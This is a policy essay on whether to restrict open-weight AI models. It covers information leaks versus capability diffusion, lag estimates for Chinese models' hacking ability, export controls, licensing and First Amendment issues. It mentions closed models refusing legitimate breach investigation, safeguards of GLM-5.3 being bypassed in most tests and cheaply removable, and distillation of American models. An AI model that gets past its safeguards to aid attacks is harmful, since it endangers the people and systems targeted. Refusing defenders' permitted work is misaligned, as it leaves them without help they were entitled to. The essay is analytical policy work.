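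Claims about information leaks and claims about the spread of capabilities need separate tests, because they can differ in what is already available elsewhere. A model may have memorised a drawing that is otherwise held by only one company, while anyone may be able to download a better model for breaking into computer networks from a Chinese developer.

### The evidence in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful open-weight models, and the NTIA collected 332 public comments for it. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones.

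The NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. A model that gives criminals instructions they could find with a search engine adds little risk. The agency advised the government to keep measuring how long open models take to match the best closed ones. It also recognized that if the government waits for evidence, it might get proof that a model is dangerous only after someone has released it.

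At the time, officials worried mainly that China would benefit from American models. According to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the same study, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A rival government could save the cost of training its own, which would make American limits on chip exports less effective. It could also run the models for military purposes without the developers knowing. The agency said nobody knew how much open models added to foreign military research.

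Open models have since become much better at hacking, which strengthens the case for restriction. But the best of them are now Chinese, so it is harder to say what restricting American releases would achieve.

### What an adversary gains

In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known military use of an American open model. Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. They had fine-tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects and hoped the tool would help with intelligence work and operational decisions.

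ChatBIT is an example of diffusion. The researchers built it on Llama, which handled general language, and supplied the military material themselves. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Llama contained an American secret. The case is also weak evidence of harm, because a paper about a prototype doesn't show that any military unit used it. More serious uses may have gone unreported, since developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

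Heidy Khlaaf doubts that models can reveal nuclear secrets and is more worried about the personal data in them. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that the debate about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from what armed forces already do with AI, including surveillance and choosing targets. Developers train commercial models on personal data and have no reliable way to prevent that data from being used for these purposes. An adversary could therefore use a commercial model, and the data in it, for targeting. They conclude that developers may need to keep personal data out of commercial models, and that military AI systems may need to be separate from those models.

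The risk in this argument falls between a leak and diffusion. A soldier's phone number is usually not controlled information, but an adversary who obtains a model that has memorised it gains a fact as well as a tool. The experiments with the Enron emails make this plausible for a small model fine-tuned on personal records, but it is less likely for a detail that appeared once in a web crawl. Weights also hold nothing newer than their training data, while an adversary can buy recent location data from commercial brokers. The argument applies to closed models too, so it supports limits on training data more than limits on open weights. Khlaaf and her co-authors themselves think the policy debate has focused too narrowly on matters such as the release of weights.

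The strongest evidence that open models are valuable to adversaries concerns hacking. Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, and report that it can build complete attacks on software without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had announced its own first model with this ability, the closed Claude Mythos Preview, five months before the paper. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

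Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Irregular, a security research company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

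An open model can be an attacker's best option even if it is weaker than the leading closed models. A closed model may refuse to write an attack, and its operator can close the attacker's account. The attacker may get more out of a weaker model that runs on a rented machine and complies with such requests.

Attackers have already used open AI tools against real targets. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. It is hard to know whether a closed model would have worked as well. OpenAI told the NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted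 state-linked hackers who were using its closed models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the weights themselves. The NTIA also noted that hackers had used those closed models even though open ones were available.

There is no comparable evidence for leaks. Nobody has publicly shown that an adversary recovered a secret from an open-weight model, although an intelligence service that had done so would be unlikely to announce it. The bank breaches are evidence of diffusion. They don't support searching training data for secrets, because a model can find a flaw in a bank's software without having trained on classified text.

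### A lag of four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking problems and five attempts at each, then found closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates. Two Chinese open-weight models were a few months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

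The institute also ran a longer test, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

Open models also cost less to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker with a small budget could therefore afford many more attempts.

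These estimates are rough. Only eight of the 70 problems were at expert level, and the simulated network had no staff or software defending it. The institute did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The lag also varies by subject. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months across a broad set of abilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

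AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. For a few weeks it looked as if they might not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a new model that the two institutes tested shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

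GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is right, an open model matched the April jump within about five months, well within AISI's range. The House committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models would stay six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

With a lag this short, a restriction mainly gives defenders time. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws from the first day. This is probably the best argument for restricting a frontier release, but it justifies a delay of only months. A restriction does not prevent attacks that criminals could carry out with GLM-5.3 anyway.

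However, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. An open model that can attack a hospital's unpatched server is a danger to the hospital even if a closed model could do it faster.

### Whether adversaries can get it elsewhere

When export officials assess foreign availability, they ask whether an adversary can get the same thing from a source outside the country that controls it. For general-purpose open models, the answer in late 2026 is usually yes. Three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were each the most cyber-capable open-weight model for a time. The House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

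If a government forbade an American university from releasing a model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, a ransomware gang would instead download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published under the permissive MIT licence. The Chinese army would lose even less, since it can turn to Chinese developers. The ChatBIT researchers may have had good reason to start from an American model, but a team doing the same work today would not need one.

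Releasing a model stronger than those already available could still help rivals. If an American company published the weights of its best closed model, every rival would gain a model they could not download elsewhere. A weapons manufacturer that released a specialised model trained on its own test data could also give rivals something new, because foreign laboratories may have nothing similar. Foreign availability therefore undermines a general restriction on open models, but not every restriction on an individual release.

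Supporters of restriction can also reply that the Chinese models owe part of their strength to American ones. In a September 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens of output from American models since at least late 2024. They described this distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. If the agencies are right, stopping it could widen the gap between American and Chinese models and make restricting American weights more useful.

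However, a ban on open releases would not have prevented this, because the companies did it through closed models. They bought subscriptions, used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and trained their own models on the answers. Much of the capability spread even though the American developers had kept their weights private.

Foreign availability looks different for leaks, because a secret is hard to get elsewhere. But most of the passages a general-purpose model is likely to reproduce are ones an adversary could find without it. The main exception is small models fine-tuned on a private archive.

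The case for restriction is probably weaker for secrets that a model works out for itself. The Law Reform Institute's test suggested that closed American models can produce export-controlled information in answer to plain questions. If an American model can derive a weapon component's design from public facts, a Chinese model of similar ability probably can too. Withholding the American weights would then protect the design only until a foreign model caught up, as with hacking.

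People who argue for restricting tools often assume that withholding a tool works for as long as withholding a secret. The German physicists of 1940 had no other source for the American carbon measurement, so withholding it worked for years. Withholding a hacking model works only for months because it has competitors.

### What it means that nobody can recall a release

Nobody seriously disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people would modify or use it. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing time.

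This matters more the longer the released thing stays useful. The dimensions of a missile part remain useful to an enemy while the missile is in service, which may be decades. A hacking model loses some of its value as defenders repair the flaws it can find and as better models appear. But many organisations repair their software slowly, and AISI is right to treat the release of a dangerous model as a permanent risk.

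A developer has far more control over a closed model than an open one. Anthropic could shut off Fable and Mythos within hours in June 2026 only because customers had never held the weights. But that control is incomplete, since the answers that Chinese companies collected for distillation can no more be recalled than a published file can.

An open release cannot be withdrawn, which is a reason to check the model carefully beforehand. That does not by itself show that the release is dangerous, because a harmless model cannot be withdrawn either.

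### What a restriction would stop

A narrow review of the training data can provide most of the protection against leaks. A general ban on open weights would block models that contain no secrets, and it would miss leaks through a storage link like Microsoft's or a dataset of diplomatic cables, because neither involves publishing weights. It also wouldn't cover closed models, even though researchers with the right prompts have gotten commercial models to reproduce most of a Harry Potter book.

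Searching a release for secrets does not stop the model's capabilities from spreading. To limit that spread, reviewers would have to test what the model can do, and the government would need some power over the developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

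American law does not apply to most of the relevant developers. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, but it still released GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The delay was voluntary and short compared with the months that Project Glasswing gave defenders, but it suggests that Chinese developers might accept some testing before release.

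#### Anthropic's position

Amid reports in July 2026 that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the model is open. He thinks the worst case may be a model trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. To prevent it, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop large-scale distillation.

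He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of this, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. He accepts that this would only work if it were global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

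Amodei's reasoning about a ban on use is convincing, because a rule that stops an American delivery company from running a Chinese model does not stop a hacker from running it. But his testing proposal may be more restrictive than it sounds. If a very capable open model fails a test because users can remove its safeguards, the developer's only remedy may be to keep the weights private. Amodei points to research on training methods that might avoid this outcome, but he wants testing to settle whether they work. Until these methods work, mandatory testing could block the most capable open releases even without a ban on open models.

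Amodei's critics doubt his motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration, has said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the companies missing from an industry letter in favour of open weights were more interesting than those that signed it. Anthropic had not signed. Amodei's arguments may still be right, but his company's commercial interest is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to run the tests.

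### What openness is worth

A restriction aimed at preventing leaks can impose a fairly small burden. It takes staff time, discards some harmless documents, and may delay a release. A restriction aimed at preventing diffusion is much more burdensome because it keeps useful models from everyone in order to keep them from a few.

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft, compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and systems used by the American military. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. On security, they claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

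One incident supports the claim about defenders. In 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so its staff used GLM-5.2. Defenders often need to do what attackers do, such as taking apart malicious code, and a closed model may not be able to tell defenders from attackers. Programmes like Project Glasswing can solve this for organisations that have already joined, but a small company usually finds out it needs help on the day of the attack.

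Open releases also help safety researchers, because some experiments require direct access to a model's weights, including some of AISI's work on how models function internally. The methods for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data and for measuring what a model has memorised also come largely from researchers who could examine open models.

Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders in every field, citing biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine takes months to develop and years to distribute. In software, by contrast, a defender can send a repair to millions of computers at once. Openness may therefore be better for many hacking tools but not for biological ones, which is a reason to test each kind of danger separately. AISI makes no claim about biology from its hacking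 results, and others should not use the four-to-seven-month estimate to make one.

#### Dependence on someone else's model

Open weights protect users from losing access. When Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos in June, customers around the world, including companies in allied countries that had done nothing wrong, lost both models without warning. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept working. AISI lists this among the benefits of openness, because a provider cannot alter or discontinue a model that runs on the user's own machines.

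In 2024 the NTIA expected American open models to strengthen alliances. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that supported open models, and suggested that developing countries with access to American open models might use fewer models from rival states. It also thought wide use of American models would help the United States set international standards. These benefits depend on American models being good enough for other countries to choose them.

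Many customers now choose Chinese open-weight models, even in the United States, where the House committees found them in wide use across the economy, though much of that use is hard to trace. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, about how these companies adopt such models. They compare the situation to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment through rural America, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They also note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

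The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because Beijing could not disable a model that an American company has already downloaded, just as Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3 from a criminal. But Beijing could withhold the next model, and the company would still face the cost of switching when its current one became outdated. The model could also have hidden faults or biases that ordinary testing might miss, which the committees consider a growing risk.

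Restricting American open releases would make this dependence worse. A Polish hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers cannot send them to a closed American model, so without good American weights to download, it will probably use Chinese ones. The House committees want the United States to build a competitive open alternative, and the Energy Department has promised to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1.

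## What restrictions are on offer, and what has been adopted?

As of December 2026, an American company can usually publish the weights of a general-purpose model without asking the government for permission. China has drafted rules that would require a licence for some releases, though officials promise to grant it automatically to developers who open-source AI technology. Most other restrictions are still proposals. They mainly concern what a model can do, and few would reveal whether its training data contains a secret document.

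### The main proposals

| Measure | Who decides | What it would catch | Ways around it | Use against information leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | The developer, after hearing from testers | Dangerous abilities that the testers look for | Decline to take part | Little, unless testers have the secrets to compare |
| Compulsory licensing of weights | A government agency | Models above a set level of ability | Publish from another country | Some, if applicants must account for their data |
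| Staged or vetted access | The developer | Problems that early recipients notice | A recipient passes the file on | Some, while few people hold copies |
| Duties on hosting sites | The site, or officials who notify it | Files that someone has identified | Rename the file or share it directly | Good for datasets and code, but only after the leak |
| Controls on chips, cloud computing and technical help | Export officials | Training and large-scale use abroad | Smuggle or rent chips | Almost none |
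| Legal safe harbour | Congress sets the terms | Whatever the required tests cover | Do without the protection | Some, if it rewards prompt reporting |

### Testing and licensing

Governments can set up voluntary testing quickly because it needs no new law, but the testers cannot stop a release. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, they could publish their findings, but Moonshot AI decided what to do with the weights.

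Practice tasks can reveal a model's hacking ability, but testers need access to secret information to check whether a model leaks it. Few developers have a partner with that access, like the American nuclear agency that worked with Anthropic.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a compulsory scheme in which a developer would need government approval to train a powerful model, publish its weights or sell access to it. One precedent it uses is drug approval, in which a company deals with the regulator from early research until after the drug is on sale. The comparison fails after release, because a regulator can take a drug off the market if it learns of a dangerous side effect, but it cannot recall published weights. Even the industry letter in favour of open weights acknowledges that developers lose control after release. A licensing agency would therefore need to identify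 serious risks before it approved publication.

The agency would probably also need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher warn that even with this authority, the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

A licensing scheme could help with leaks if applicants had to account for their training data. A contractor that fine-tuned a model on 5,000 engineering reports could list them all, although it might know little about what the original model was trained on. A company that trained on a web crawl could only describe its filters. Licensing open weights would also not cover closed models, and the Law Reform Institute's staff point out in Just Security that restrictions on weights do not solve the separate problem of controlled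 information in a model's answers.

Mark and Scher also consider classifying some AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as precedent. This would create a new kind of controlled information. A training method that any university can publish today might become secret, and a public code repository containing it would then be a leak.

### Staged release and hosting sites

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for options between open and closed release, combined with more investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society for the risks. A developer might, for example, give the weights first to a few security companies, then to universities, and finally to everyone.

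If a university in the second group found a restricted drawing in the accompanying dataset, the developer could ask 20 recipients to delete it, which it could not do after a public release. But any recipient could also leak what they received. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download.

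American export law discourages staged release, because the exclusion for published material in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does not cover model weights shared only with vetted researchers. A government that wants staged releases would have to change this rule.

The law could require sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove files that officials identify, or to scan uploads for restricted material. This is the only proposal that clearly covers datasets and code as well as weights. A scan for classification markings would catch a careless upload of a marked document, but it would have missed the 16,000 diplomatic cables that Zainab and colleagues posted in August 2026, because they had deleted the markings.

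Removal notices also have a drawback, since anyone watching the site can infer from a notice about an obscure dataset that the file is worth having. Governments already avoid confirming that leaked documents are real, so officials might prefer not to request the removal of some files.

Model files are harder to police. A site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party note that developers can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. People can also avoid hosting sites, as Mistral AI did when it released Mixtral through BitTorrent.

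### Chips, cloud computing and technical help

Governments can also restrict what people need to use a model. Khawam argues that export controls still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Webster (2026) estimates in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

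Chip controls have gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China buys large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully and gets around the controls through cloud computing, by renting chips in someone else's data centres. The controls may even encourage open releases. Webster points out that Chinese companies without enough chips struggle to serve customers while they train their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware.

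Technical help is easier to control than a published file because a particular person has to provide it. The ITAR already require Americans to get approval before helping foreigners design or use weapons, even if the help relies entirely on public information. An American engineer who fine-tuned an open model for a foreign missile manufacturer could break this rule, even though downloading the model was legal.

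None of these controls does much about leaks, because extracting one memorised passage may take only a few hours on a rented machine.

### Safe harbours

Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. A safe harbour protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies claiming this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

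The proposal would increase the number of open releases, as intended. According to the proposal, developers often choose Chinese models because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The evaluation might detect dangerous abilities, but it would find leaks only if the evaluators looked for them.

Another kind of safe harbour would protect developers whose own tests might produce evidence against them. It could also cover a company that finds a missile drawing in a dataset it has already published. The Commerce and State Departments both treat voluntary disclosure of an export violation as a reason for leniency, but neither guarantees immunity. Congress could waive civil penalties for developers who made reasonable checks and reported a leak promptly. It would need to define "reasonable checks" carefully, because otherwise a company could obtain protection by running one easy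 test.

### The American position in December 2026

In late July 2026, the Trump administration seemed ready to act against Chinese open models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. Uren (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026) expected the administration to list some Chinese companies, but argued against banning foreign open models outright. American companies use these models because they are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware, and are good at security work.

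Distillation may explain less than the administration suggested. Uren cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think it could account for Kimi K3's performance, although OpenAI competes with the model's developer, Moonshot AI. If Ball is right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than officials hope. An Entity List designation is also a poor way to keep a model out of the United States, because it does not forbid Americans to download the listed company's files.

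The debate had produced no general ban by 20 November, when the House committees reported that American businesses were still adopting the models. The committees recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models businesses run, penalising illicit distillation, sharing information about threats and agreeing durable rules with allies. These measures address dependence on China and the spread of hacking tools, but have little to do with American secrets in open releases.

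The White House had meanwhile finished its own framework for reviewing new models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials completed it in early August after two months, discussed it privately with AI companies and did not plan to publish it. Participation is voluntary, and the tests measure a model's hacking ability before its public release. The framework reportedly covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported that American open-weight models were exempt. Outsiders can't check these accounts against the text or see how it defines "state of the art".

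Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons for the exemption. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so reviewing them would achieve little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that compete with China's. The second reason fits a statement by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI.

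The first reason is weaker. Testers can measure what a model does without its safeguards, and the result is most useful before a release that nobody can undo. If the reports are accurate, the government has also asked for early tests of models but exempted those that developers cannot correct after release.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes two bills in Congress that would give export officials more power. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would restrict foreign access to advanced chips through the cloud. The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act would let the Commerce Department control exports of certain AI systems. The second bill is closer to a licensing scheme for weights, but its effect on open releases would depend on whether published models stayed exempt, as they were under the AI Diffusion Rule.

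### China's draft export controls

In 2026, Chinese officials encouraged open models while preparing to control them. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage openness and sharing. Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. The phrase Xi used for openness appears in a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable.

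Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so he infers that it considered the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict releases, because it already monitors the platforms they would have to use to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

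AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes discussions in July between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry formally proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports.

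China's Ministry of Commerce told journalists that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies, including AI that generates and alters malicious code. The other 26 would need a licence, including AI that helps find software flaws. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as an export, but installing the model on computers abroad would. The American order against Fable and Mythos in June relied on almost the opposite theory, which treated remote use as an export.

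Under the draft, technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A company that open-sources AI technology would get an automatic licence. The ministry says this would let the company export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork.

#### A rule about training data

One part of the draft deals directly with information leaks. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. To show that the ban applied, officials would only need to show what the developer had used for training, without extracting a secret from the weights.

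This avoids the difficult question of how much a model must reproduce before it "contains" controlled information. But it may also ban models that memorised nothing, and a developer cannot comply if it does not know its training set included sensitive data. The draft also seems to share a weakness with the American EAR. If someone published such a model without permission, the developer might argue that the technology was already public and therefore exempt.

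#### How far the draft goes

Observers disagree about how much will change. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted two weeks before the announcement that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. The draft only partly supports his prediction. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for openness may be changing, which would have consequences for countries that rely on Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes a middle view, that Beijing is not stopping the releases but is making clear that it can.

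The Straits Times' interpretation fits the text best. An automatic licence gives the government advance notice of a release without blocking it. Officials could later stop granting licences automatically for the strongest models without designing a new system.

The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the bans and licences will apply only once the ministries put a final list into effect. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on 16 October. Exporters must state the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. This suits a contract with one foreign customer, but a developer who posts weights for anyone to download would struggle to provide these details.

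### Are model weights speech?

Unlike China's, an American licensing scheme would have to contend with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are laws or orders that block publication in advance, and they presume that classic ones are unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government can justify such a restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* was a rare case in which the government persuaded a judge.

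Whether this rule covers weights depends partly on whether publishing them counts as speech. No court has settled the question, and the nearest precedents concern encryption software.

#### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and needed a licence to publish it. He sued, arguing that the requirement prevented him from teaching his work or discussing it at conferences. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999.

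Two other appeals courts reached compatible conclusions. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that source code is protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be partly speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

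Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before it could do so.

#### Arguments on each side

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train a model but not the weights. Engineers write training code in languages that other people read, and they discuss it with one another. Nobody discusses billions of weights one by one, and even specialists understand little of how they work. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and say the judges in Bernstein's case declined to extend protection to object code. But the panel was ruling on source code and described its decision as narrow, so the case is weak support for their view.

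If they are right, the government could restrict the weights more easily than the code that produced them. Leaving the code unrestricted would matter little for the largest models, since few people could afford to repeat the training.

The opposing argument is that weights are protected speech because of what they produce. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech, even though buyers receive them as object code they can't read. A language model produces text, so its weights may have a better claim to protection than an encryption program. Mark and Scher acknowledge a related argument, that it may be impossible to separate the functional parts of a language model from the parts that let it express anything. They also accept that people who use a model to write have free speech rights in what they write.

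The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. A Chinese company has no obvious First Amendment right to publish in America, but an American who wants to download its model could argue that a ban interferes with their right to receive it.

A court could accept much of this and still allow some restrictions, as the judges did in the DVD case. The government could defend a rule against publishing models that can hack into banks by pointing to what the models do, without objecting to any idea. A rule against publishing weights that contain a secret would be harder to defend against a free speech challenge, because the government would be objecting to the information itself, as it did in *The Progressive*.

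The government has a stronger legal case for restricting its own staff and contractors, because they agree to have their publications reviewed as a condition of access to secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without approval. A defence contractor that fine-tuned a model on restricted reports would therefore have a weaker free speech defence than a university that accidentally collected a leaked cable.

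#### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme to license them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent, since a court might otherwise strike down the scheme after agencies have spent years building it.

The Supreme Court described what such protections involve in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Court said the board had to decide within a short, fixed period. To stop a film, the board had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The panel in Bernstein's case objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked such safeguards and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

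If these requirements applied to weights, an agency might have 30 days to test a model. The developer could then publish unless the agency objected, in which case the agency would have to explain to a judge which ability was dangerous and how it had measured it. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June would not have met this standard, because it took effect immediately and gave no details of the danger.

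Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval scheme with good procedures even if model weights count as speech. They regard such a scheme as an administrative prior restraint, which courts treat more leniently than a direct ban on publishing particular information.

The safeguards would be awkward to apply to weights. An agency that missed its deadline could not reverse the release, whereas a film board that did so might only let an offensive film into cinemas for a week. The agency would need enough staff to finish its tests on time, and a judge might have to extend the delay when the results were unclear. In a dispute over a suspected secret, the government would have to prove that the information was sensitive without disclosing it, so the judge would probably have to hear some of the evidence in private.
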